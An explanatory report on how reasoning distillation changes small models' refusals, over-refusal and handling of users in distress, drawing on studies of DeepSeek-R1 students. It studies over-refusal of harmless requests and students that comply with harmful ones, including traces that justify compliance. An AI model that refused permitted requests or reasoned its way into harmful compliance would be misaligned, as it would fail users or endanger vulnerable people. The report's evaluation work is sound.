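# Reasoning distillation and behaviour in sensitive conversations: refusals, tone and responses to distress

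## How reasoning distillation works and what makes a conversation sensitive

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model (the student) to work through problems step by step by imitating the written reasoning of a larger one (the teacher). Developers favour the method because it produces models that get strong results in mathematics and programming and cost little to run, so the training material is mostly mathematics, code and science. People use the student as they would any chatbot. Some ask it for help with a crime, and others write to it when they are frightened, lonely or thinking of suicide.

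Little of the training material resembles such messages, so it is unclear how the training affects a model's answers to them. Researchers have compared models before and after distillation on refusals, meaning whether a model declines harmful requests. There is much less evidence on tone, empathy and the handling of distress, and most of it is indirect. In both areas, the effects depend on what a student learns during distillation and what it had learned beforehand.

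### Learning from a reasoning trace

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Training on a huge body of web pages and books produces a pretrained model, which continues text plausibly but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Turning it into a chatbot usually takes two more kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example texts token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Safety training, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer risky ones with care, can use either method.

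A reasoning model has learned to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. The trace often reads like someone thinking aloud, as the model restates the problem, tries an approach, writes "Wait" and goes back to check a step. Some models have a thinking mode that can be turned off, so that they answer immediately. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Korean company LG trained its EXAONE-4.0 models to answer with and without thinking, teaching both modes together.

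Distillation turns the teacher's traces into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Each example consists of a question Q, a trace R made up of tokens r₁ to r_N, and an answer A. The student has to predict the trace and then the answer. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, write the standard version as

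$$\mathcal{L}(Q,R,A) = \ell(A \mid Q \oplus R) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell(r_t \mid Q \oplus R_{<t})$$

The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and R_{<t} is the part of the trace before token t. The loss function ℓ compares the student's prediction with the teacher's actual text. With cross-entropy, a common choice, the loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The answer term sums the same kind of loss over the tokens of the answer.

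Suppose the teacher's trace continues with "Wait", and the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.1 and "So" a probability of 0.5. The loss is 2.30, even if continuing from "So" would have led to the same correct solution. Training then adjusts the student's weights (the numbers inside the model, also called parameters) to make "Wait" more likely in that position. The loss measures how closely the student imitates the teacher's phrasing, layout and length as well as its mathematics.

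The training loss is also computed only on the examples. If none of them contains a harmful request or a person in distress, the loss is the same whether the student keeps or drops its earlier way of answering such messages. This alone does not show that the student drops it, but nobody watching the training figures would notice if it did.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller student models with 1.5 to 70 billion. Later projects copied the training method or compared their own with it, and safety researchers tested the students. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, and the order of its steps limits what the students could have learned.

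The team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then put it through a first stage of reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers. They used the resulting checkpoint (a saved state of a model partway through training) to produce most of the distillation data. For each prompt, they sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

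To these DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds: writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself, and software engineering such as program repair. Part of this material came from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. For some of the tasks V3 wrote a trace before answering, while a plain "hello" got a reply without one. The full set, with shares worked out from DeepSeek's counts, looks like this:

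| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

(The general row is below 200,000, probably because the software-engineering examples are counted as code.) General material makes up more than a fifth of the examples, but its texts are short. Because the loss adds up over tokens, the last column better reflects the emphasis of the training. Mathematics and code account for 92% of that column.

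DeepSeek lists no domain for safety or emotional support. The general part includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play, and the reused V3 data may well contain some refusals or comforting replies, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many. For the traces in the non-reasoning part, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs and a natural, engaging tone, and wanted each trace to start from who the user is, their situation and what they need but have not asked for. A student model could in principle learn some attentiveness within a single exchange from such examples. But the examples average 1.0 to 1.1 rounds of conversation, which DeepSeek warns may limit R1 in longer conversations, and a person in crisis may write dozens of messages.

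DeepSeek fine-tuned both V3-Base and the students on the same 800,000 examples. Only V3-Base then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning, which produced the finished R1. That stage introduced a safety reward model, a scoring system trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The paper's detailed account of the data identifies the earlier checkpoint, from before this stage, as the source of the reasoning examples. An appendix loosely describes the examples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a study of four reasoning models, repeats that description. Because the reasoning examples came from the earlier checkpoint, any caution R1 gained in the last stage could not have reached the students through them.

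DeepSeek trained each student on the whole set two or three times in batches of 64, or roughly 25,000 to 38,000 weight updates. It ran no reinforcement learning on the students, although it thought this could improve them substantially, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for them either. The students also trained without the small penalty that R1's reinforcement learning included for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, because the standard distillation loss has no such term.

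Distillation worked well for reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek put the same starting model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from May 2024. DeepSeek's benchmarks for the students covered only mathematics, science and programming, so it was left to outsiders to examine how the students behaved in other conversations.

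### Which students began as chat models

A student can lose a habit of refusing only if its starting model, the exact checkpoint from which its training began, had that habit. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the starting model for each student. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is a family from Meta. In both families, "Instruct" in a model's name means that the developer has already tuned it for chat.

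| Student | Starting model | State before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained with a focus on mathematics, no chat tuning |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained with a focus on mathematics, no chat tuning |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Raw pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Raw pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Raw pretrained |
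| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Tuned for chat |

So only the largest student began as a chat model. Secondary papers differ on this. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which tested all six students, lists an Instruct model as the origin of each. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* agrees with DeepSeek on the two students it covers, the Llama 8B and the Qwen 7B, and a description of the models hosted by the cloud company Novita AI traces the Llama 8B student to "Llama3.1-8B-Base". DeepSeek's own list is the most trustworthy, since DeepSeek trained the students and published the list alongside the learning rate it used for each one.

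The mix-up is understandable because researchers use "base model" for both a raw pretrained model and whatever checkpoint a round of fine-tuning starts from. DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in a column headed "Base Model". The introduction to its paper also compares the students with their "original instruction-tuned counterparts", which a hasty reader could mistake for the starting points.

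This difference affects how to interpret comparisons between the students and Meta's Instruct models. If the Llama 8B student refuses fewer harmful requests than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, distillation may not have removed anything, because the student was built from the same base model but never went through Meta's chat and safety tuning. The 70B student was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself, so comparing those two does show what changed after distillation. Pretraining can also expose a base model to chatbot answers. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models, and it thought V3-Base might have absorbed knowledge from them. A base model could pick up habits of refusing in the same way.

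### Smaller and newer recipes

Developers can also distil reasoning with a small data set. The developers who publish as simplescaling trained s1.1-32B on about 1,000 examples; DeepSeek used about 800 times as many. They first built the set with traces from Google's Gemini, then replaced these with traces from R1. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality, and training on the whole pool brought no substantial gain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes s1.1 as a family that spans several sizes of Qwen model, with the 32B version as the main one.

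Part of s1.1's performance comes from budget forcing, a technique applied while the model is running. When the model is about to end its trace, the software suppresses the end marker and appends "Wait", up to four times, so that the model keeps checking its work. With budget forcing, s1.1-32B roughly matched DeepSeek's 32B student on two of the four tests that simplescaling reported, which were 500 mathematics problems (95.4 against 94.3) and graduate-level science questions (63.6 against 62.1). It scored well below the student on the 2024 AIME (56.7 against 72.6) and above it on the first paper of the 2025 AIME (60.0 against 46.1). That paper has only 15 problems, so the lead amounts to about two of them.

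s1.1-32B is useful for studying behaviour because it started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already trained as a chat assistant. It was then fine-tuned on a small number of traces, all about reasoning. If it refuses less than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. DeepSeek's own 32B student started from the base version of the same Qwen model, so if it refuses less than the Instruct version, we can't infer that fine-tuning reduced its refusals.

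Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's 7B student, falls between the two extremes. It learned from 350,000 checked R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science and started, as DeepSeek's did, from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B skipped reinforcement learning and learned from a much larger Qwen3 model. It trained both on text the teacher wrote ("off-policy") and on text it wrote itself, with the teacher's probabilities as the target ("on-policy"). "Distilled" therefore covers procedures that differ in starting model, data and who writes the training text, so a result about one may not hold for another.

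### What makes a conversation sensitive

None of these recipes defines a good answer to a person in distress. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to define one in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. It describes changes to the chatbot made with advice from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Because it concerns OpenAI's own models and does not discuss distillation, this report uses it as a standard for judging answers, not as evidence about student models.

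OpenAI named three areas of sensitive conversation. The first is psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, including isolated delusions. The second is self-harm and suicide, where the company wants its models to recognise indirect signals as well as explicit statements. The third is emotional reliance on AI, such as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's estimates, which are uncertain, are that each area involves between 0.07% and 0.15% of users in a given week, with some overlap. Depression is not a separate area, because OpenAI treated its most acute form as part of the work on suicide.

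A conversation is sensitive here if the user shows distress, risk of self-harm, signs of psychosis or mania, or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Everyday sadness is a borderline case. A disappointed student and a suicidal one may both want a kind reply, but a mistake is far more harmful to the suicidal student.

A sensitive conversation can require a lot of a model even when the user asks for nothing it should refuse, as two of OpenAI's sample replies show. In one, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear and states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor, gives the number of an American crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening. In the other, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply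 is friendly, but it describes the chatbot as an addition to human company and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

### Four behaviours that can change separately

Studies of distilled models often report a single figure for "safety". For sensitive conversations at least four behaviours need separate measurement.

Refusal is the easiest behaviour to count. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that declines every request has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Tone covers whether a reply is warm or clinical, brief or long-winded, and a few plain sentences or a page of headings. The remaining behaviour is recognising risk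 and acting on it, which includes noticing hints of risk and asking about them, declining to confirm a delusion, and pointing to people who can help.

A single question can involve refusals, tone and responses to distress. Suppose a user asks for the largest safe dose of a common painkiller. A parent with a feverish child needs the figure and a reminder to check the label, so a model that declines has over-refused. If the same question follows several messages about having no reason to go on, giving only the figure would be dangerous, and simply refusing would leave the user's distress unaddressed. The reply has to respond to the earlier messages in a tone that keeps the user talking.

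Distillation could affect these behaviours differently. A student might refuse as often as before but start replying in numbered lists, or it might sound kinder but miss more hints. More warmth is not always better, because a very affectionate chatbot may deepen the isolation of a user who is already pulling away from friends and family. This is why OpenAI's friendly reply to such a user also steers them towards other people.

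Standard safety measures capture only part of what matters in a sensitive conversation. Ma and colleagues note that researchers usually judge safety by searching a reply for defensive phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot help you", or by asking another language model whether the reply is safe. They used the second method, with 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. Both methods suit a request to write software for breaking into computers, where a good answer is mostly a refusal. Tone and the handling of risk need human judgement, or an automatic grader built to copy it, and human raters do not fully agree. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict in 71 to 77% of cases.

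The two kinds of measurement can give opposite results when a model flatly refuses. For example, someone writes that they want to die and asks how to do it, and the model replies with a one-line apology. A search for defensive phrases counts that reply as safe, and it does withhold the method. But OpenAI trains its models to also direct such a person to professional help, such as a crisis line, and the reply fails by that standard.

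## Refusals before and after distillation

Researchers measure how distillation affects refusals by giving the same harmful requests to a student model and a chat model from the same family, then comparing how often each refuses. The comparison isolates the effect of distillation only if the student was that chat model before distillation, which is true of only one of DeepSeek's six students.

### Students that began as chat models

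In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing four students alongside the exact chat models they started from. Two of the students are s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The other two, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker-32B, learned from an open dataset of 114,000 mathematics, science, programming and puzzle examples with R1 traces.

The harmful requests came from StrongReject, a set of plainly worded requests for specific, harmful information. GPT-4o graded the answers. The team also ran IFEval, which has about 500 instructions that software can check, such as a minimum word count. All figures are percentages.

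| Student | Starting model | Refusals: before → after | IFEval: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.21 → 37.29 | 67.84 → 34.20 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00 → 46.04 | 77.26 → 54.16 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00 → 49.38 | 77.26 → 37.34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.63 → 89.17 | 89.83 → 76.89 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed to refuse one in twenty harmful requests, while each of the two students trained from it failed to refuse more than half. The amount of training data seems to have mattered little. The refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points in s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000 examples, and by 49 points in OpenThinker-32B, which learned from 114,000. R1, whose traces the three Qwen students learned from, refused 95.62% of the requests, according to the 2025 version of *Trade-offs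 in Large Reasoning Models*, so the students also refused far less often than their teacher.

The 70B student's refusals weakened much less, but the share of harmful requests it did not refuse still rose from 4.4% to 10.8%. It is larger than the other students and belongs to a different family, and its training set included general material as well as reasoning. Any of these differences could have protected its refusals, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

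The true refusal rates may be lower than the table shows. GPT-4o's grading instructions, which the 2025 version reproduces, count an answer as a refusal if the model declines, but also if the answer contains nothing relevant or nothing specific enough to help. A student that tries to comply but produces a useless answer is therefore counted as refusing.

Safety ratings of the 70B student also vary by grader. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, gave it StrongReject requests too, but graded its responses with Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard rated only 55.3% of them safe. One likely reason for the gap is that Jiang's team assessed the trace together with the answer, and a trace can contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. They also had GPT-4o compare the student with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a mixed set of 350 pairs of responses.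 The Instruct model won 45.7% and the student 32.3%. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safety assessment of R1, likewise found that distillation had made a model less safe on every test. The studies all found that safety fell on these mostly English tests, but the size of the drop differed.

Automatic graders all make a substantial number of errors on this material. Jiang and colleagues asked people to label 360 responses from reasoning models, and 88 were too ambiguous to label. On the remaining 272, a search for refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time and Llama Guard 88.2%. Errors at these rates could not easily produce a drop from 95% to 46%, but they could matter for a drop of six points.

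### Following instructions over several turns

The students also became worse at following instructions, but not in proportion to their loss of refusals. s1.1-32B kept slightly more of its refusals than OpenThinker-32B but lost far more on IFEval, and the 70B student lost twice as many points on IFEval as on refusals. Zhao and colleagues think that the traces deal mainly with the content of a request and too little with its formal requirements. In one of their examples, the user specified the exact closing sentence, and the 70B student planned its answer well but added an extra "the" to that sentence.

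Developers also use instructions to control how a chatbot treats vulnerable people. A company might tell its model to keep replies short, avoid medical advice and give a crisis number whenever a user mentions suicide. A student model that follows fewer formatting instructions may also follow fewer of these, although IFEval doesn't test this.

Zhao and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 10. Overall losses were modest, ranging from 0.08 points for the 70B student to 0.61 for OpenThinker-7B. The distilled models lost more on the follow-up than on the opening request, though the team reports this only in a chart. Weaker second answers are a reason for concern because people in distress often reveal gradually how serious their situation is. This is only indirect evidence, though, because the test measures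 general helpfulness in dialogue, not whether a model notices a change in someone's mood.

### What happens when the student skips its trace

A student that refuses less may have lost the ability to refuse, or may still have it but fail to use it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the trace without retraining the model. In one condition, they turned thinking off by placing the end-of-trace marker right after the user's request, so the student had to answer at once. In another, GPT-4o condensed the student's own trace and the student answered from the summary. A third condition was the same, except that the summary began with the first sentence of the original trace. The table gives the refusal rate in each condition, again on the plain requests.

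| Student | Full trace | No trace | Summary | Summary plus original first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.29 | 79.79 | 50.83 | 37.50 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.04 | 88.54 | 65.00 | 52.29 |
| s1.1-32B | 49.38 | 64.79 | 53.96 | 52.29 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.17 | 99.17 | 93.54 | 92.29 |

Each student has the same weights in every column. The OpenThinker models had therefore kept the ability to refuse, since most of the lost refusals returned when they answered without reasoning first. The 70B student even refused more often than its starting model. s1.1-32B recovered only about a third of the refusals it had lost, so the training seems to have changed its direct answers as well.

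Some of the recovery may not be real caution. With thinking off, OpenThinker-7B fell from 39.04% to 15.96% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, and the 70B student fell from 71.57% to 41.17%. Weaker models write more useless answers, which the grader counts as refusals. Lost ability cannot be the whole explanation, though, since s1.1-32B did slightly better on MMLU-Pro with thinking off and still refused more. The team also reported no over-refusal rate with thinking off, and general reluctance would produce the same rise in refusals.

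Putting one sentence back at the start of the summary (last column) cut OpenThinker-7B's refusal rate by 13 points, almost to its rate with the full trace, and OpenThinker-32B's by a similar amount. Reasoning traces often open by restating the request as a task to complete, which may lead the student to comply before its reasoning addresses whether it should. The effect was below two points for the other two students, so it may depend on the training data.

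### Unsafe traces and unsafe answers

A simpler way to study the trace's role is to check whether unsafe traces accompany unsafe answers. Jiang and colleagues split the responses of R1 and its six students into trace and answer, and had Llama Guard label each part. On the plain requests, both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses and both unsafe in 34.8%. An unsafe trace preceded a safe answer in 22.4%, and a safe trace preceded an unsafe answer in only 1.7%. The answer was unsafe after 61% of the unsafe traces but only 4% of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for disguised requests alone. On these, the 70B student refused more often than its starting model (28.25% against 19.50%) but still produced both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer 63.30% of the time.

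Zhao's team calls unsafe traces the primary cause of unsafe answers. A table of this kind can't establish that, because something else may cause both. The more obviously criminal a request is, for example, the more likely a model is to both reason and answer safely. Jiang's figures also pool seven models, from a 1.5B student that was rarely safe to R1, which usually was. Pooling them would create a correlation between traces and answers even if neither affected the other within any one model. Traces also often contain a draft of the answer. If the model was already going to comply when it began to write, the harmful draft reflects that rather than causing it.

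To show that the trace affects the decision to refuse, an experiment has to change the trace while keeping the request and the model the same. The tests with no trace and with a restored first sentence do this. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports another such experiment, in which the model answered repeatedly from a fixed trace. Its choice between refusing and complying varied much less than when the trace was free to differ. These experiments show that the trace influences the decision, which the cross-tabulation alone could not show.

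Trace length calls for the same caution. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenThinker-7B's traces averaged 2,410 tokens on plain requests where it did worse than its starting model and 1,422 where it did better. A model that has decided to decline has little left to plan, so its trace will be short, and the difference doesn't establish that long reasoning makes models less cautious. When Jiang and colleagues used budget forcing to prolong the traces of DeepSeek's models, up to ten times or until a trace reached 10,000 tokens, the models became safer. They became safer still with no trace at all. The content of the student's trace evidently matters more than its length.

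### Mixed results in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, by researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six of DeepSeek's student models in Chinese. One task used multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model can identify risky content in five areas: discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and security requirements for specific services. The other used open questions, on discrimination and violation of values, that the models should decline to answer.

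The researchers scored the open answers on refusal rate, harm rate and responsibility rate. The harm rate is the share of answers with harmful content. The responsibility rate counts refusals that also offer constructive guidance, so it better reflects what a person in difficulty needs than the refusal rate does. The table compares each student with an Instruct model of the same size and family, in percentages.

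| Pair | Risk identification | Refusal rate | Responsibility rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50 → 54.44 | 58.96 → 58.96 | 49.24 → 47.08 | 15.77 → 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01 → 66.50 | 64.15 → 60.48 | 62.20 → 49.03 | 7.13 → 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 69.18 → 76.45 | 60.69 → 59.40 | 44.71 → 50.76 | 3.67 → 3.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64 → 81.88 | 63.93 → 59.40 | 63.71 → 50.54 | 0.00 → 1.30 |
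| Qwen 32B | 87.68 → 82.13 | 63.71 → 62.85 | 63.28 → 52.70 | 0.00 → 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 87.43 → 82.58 | 52.48 → 55.08 | 50.32 → 53.78 | 6.91 → 3.46 |

According to DeepSeek's list of starting models, only the 70B row compares a model before and after distillation, although the researchers describe all six rows that way. Jiang and colleagues and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) agree with DeepSeek's list.

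One of the largest differences is in risk identification, where the 14B student scores ten points lower than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The student did not start with the Instruct model's skill, so the gap shows that Alibaba's chat tuning prepared a model for this test better than DeepSeek's distillation did. The result is reversed for the 8B pair. China Unicom's researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training data contained many Chinese instructions, which would have helped a Llama model that had seen little Chinese in pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

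In the only true comparison, distillation made the 70B model worse at identifying risky content, yet it refused slightly more questions overall and gave half as many harmful answers. Refusals fell from 25.89% to 19.80% on discrimination but rose from 72.18% to 81.20% on violation of values. The distilled model refused less than its starting model on Zhao's English requests, so even for a single pair of models, the direction of the change depends on the language and subject of the test.

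The 14B student's refusal rate was only 4.5 points lower than that of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but its responsibility rate, which counts only refusals with guidance, was 13 points lower. Nearly every refusal from the Instruct model came with guidance, compared with about 85% of the student's.

The starting models may account for this too. For each of the five students that began without chat tuning, between 80% and 85% of refusals included guidance, regardless of the figure for the matching Instruct model. For the 70B student the share was 98%, up from 96% for its starting model. Distillation may preserve guidance in a model that already gives it, but only partly introduce it in one that doesn't. However, the 70B student is also the largest, and a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of the starting model.

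Low refusal rates in this test do not always mean harmful answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused fewer than two thirds of the questions but gave no harmful answers. Averaged over the six pairs, the students' refusal rate was 1.3 points lower than the Instruct models', and their harm rate was also lower, at 3.13% against 5.58%. The researchers' conclusion that distillation generally degrades safety therefore rests mainly on the results for risk identification and guidance, and on comparisons that mostly do not isolate the effect of distillation.

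### Repairing the students

China Unicom's team then tried to make the models safer by fine-tuning all six students and R1 on about 50,000 examples. The examples combined safety material on subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights with reasoning traces meant to preserve the models' problem-solving. The researchers compared each model with itself before and after this training, so the starting-model problem does not arise here.

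On average, the students' risk identification rose from 74.00% to 83.12% and their refusal rate from 59.36% to 66.92%. The responsibility rate improved most, from 50.65% to 65.88%, and the harm rate halved to 1.55%. The repaired students did better on average than the Instruct models on all four measures. With R1 included, the researchers report that the refusal rate rose by 18.39 points, but their table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, which is 8.39 points.

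The repair lowered the students' reasoning scores only slightly. The largest loss on a 500-problem mathematics test was 3.1 points, and losses in programming ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned two reasoning models on safety examples with long traces. The models became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and programming tests.

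A modest amount of further training can therefore restore refusals, and even guidance, without undoing the benefits of distillation. But China Unicom's safety examples shared subjects with its test, so the improvement may be less general than it looks. The team checked the repaired models for safety and reasoning but not for over-refusal, and some of the extra refusals could have come from a greater reluctance to answer anything that sounds risky.

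### Refusing harmless requests

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal in two of DeepSeek's distilled models using *aiXamine*, a testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that combines more than 40 tests. Four of the tests measure over-refusal, and the largest of these, OR-Bench, has 1,319 harmless requests. A language model classifies each reply as an answer or a refusal, and a higher score means fewer mistaken refusals. The safety score averages six other tests that use harmful or provocative prompts.

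| Pair (Instruct model → student) | Over-refusal score, four tests | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered | Safety score, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 83.34 → 89.90 | 77.86 → 96.59 | 89.64 → 74.97 |
| Qwen 14B | 89.45 → 79.35 | 79.23 → 58.00 | 95.51 → 84.49 |

The 7B student answers more harmless requests than the Instruct model, but it also gives more unsafe answers to harmful ones. The 14B student is also less safe than the Instruct model, yet it refuses 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, twice the Instruct model's share. It seems to be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than less cautious.

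Results on XSTest, one of the four over-refusal tests, support this for both students. XSTest pairs 250 harmless questions with 200 harmful ones that use similar words, and a model scores by answering the harmless questions and refusing the harmful ones. The 7B student scored 71.11%, compared with 79.78% for the Instruct model, and the 14B student scored 78.89%, compared with 90.00%. Deniz and colleagues conclude that distilled models generally respond more, but only one of DeepSeek's two students, the 7B, does.

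Neither row is a true before-and-after comparison. The 7B student was distilled from a mathematical starting model, so even its pretraining differs from that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues had properly matched pairs but reported no over-refusal rates for them. It is therefore still unclear whether distillation itself makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse harmless requests.

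The results also varied widely between tests, which is not visible in the averages. The 7B student gave safe answers to 50.09% of the harmful questions in the HarmfulQA collection, compared with 86.80% for the Instruct model. On provocative questions from BeaverTails, the student scored higher than the Instruct model, at 97.60% compared with 92.80%. A study using only one of these collections could therefore have reported either a large drop in safety or a small improvement, depending on which it used.

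### Missing results on self-harm

The aiXamine platform tests subjects close to a sensitive conversation. Its BeaverTails test has a category for suicide and self-harm, whose rules count a reply as unsafe if someone expresses an intention to harm themselves and the model does not direct them to professional help. This rule is closer to OpenAI's standard than a simple count of refusals is. OR-Bench also has a self-harm category, with harmless questions such as where to buy tools for preventing self-harm. But Deniz and colleagues give only a total for each test in their comparison tables. The 7B student's high score on BeaverTails may therefore include good answers about suicide, or good answers about weapons and drugs may outweigh bad ones about suicide.

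None of these studies gives a figure for how a student's answers about suicide differ from those of its starting model. China Unicom's test covers five areas, none of them devoted to self-harm, and Zhao and colleagues report a single refusal rate for all of StrongReject.

Even a separate figure would need a suitable grader. One of the harmful questions in XSTest is about what to take in order to die like the singer Amy Winehouse. The judge in aiXamine labels each reply as an answer or a refusal, and gives full credit even to a flat refusal. A reply with a question about the user's safety and a crisis number, but no explicit refusal, fits neither label.

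## Why reasoning training can weaken refusals

Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after training on reasoning traces, even when the traces contain nothing harmful. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is weight drift, in which further training of any kind can move a model's weights away from where safety training set them. The other is that the model still identifies a request as harmful but writes a justification for complying in its trace. The experiments behind both explanations measure refusals and unsafe answers, not how models respond to people in distress.

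### Harmless training data and weight drift

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests. Later training on mathematics changes those weights to reduce the loss on mathematics, and nothing in the standard distillation loss preserves the refusals. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training erases something a model learned earlier.

The problem is older than reasoning distillation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used data sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score the answers. Both models became less safe, but not by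 as much as when they were trained on openly harmful examples.

Qi's team suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Training only on helpful answers may teach a model to comply with any request. The second suggestion also fits reasoning data, in which almost every example ends with a solution.

### Limiting the drift

Ma and colleagues tested whether a student model stays safer if its weights change less during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and BLOOM-1.1B on GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers to BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They compared standard distillation with their own method, SLowED, which adds two restrictions.

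The first restriction, Slow Tuning, applies after each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Let Θⁱ be the weights before the epoch and Θⁱ⁺¹ the weights after it. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. If it exceeds a limit τ, the method shrinks the change to that limit but keeps its direction:

$$\hat{\Theta}^{i+1} = \Theta^{i} + \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Theta^{i+1}-\Theta^{i} \rVert}\,(\Theta^{i+1}-\Theta^{i})$$

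The team set τ to 0.1. If an epoch moved the weights by 10, the formula would keep only a hundredth of each change.

The second restriction, Low-Entropy Masking, leaves predictable tokens out of the loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the student is about the next token:

$$H(r_t) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

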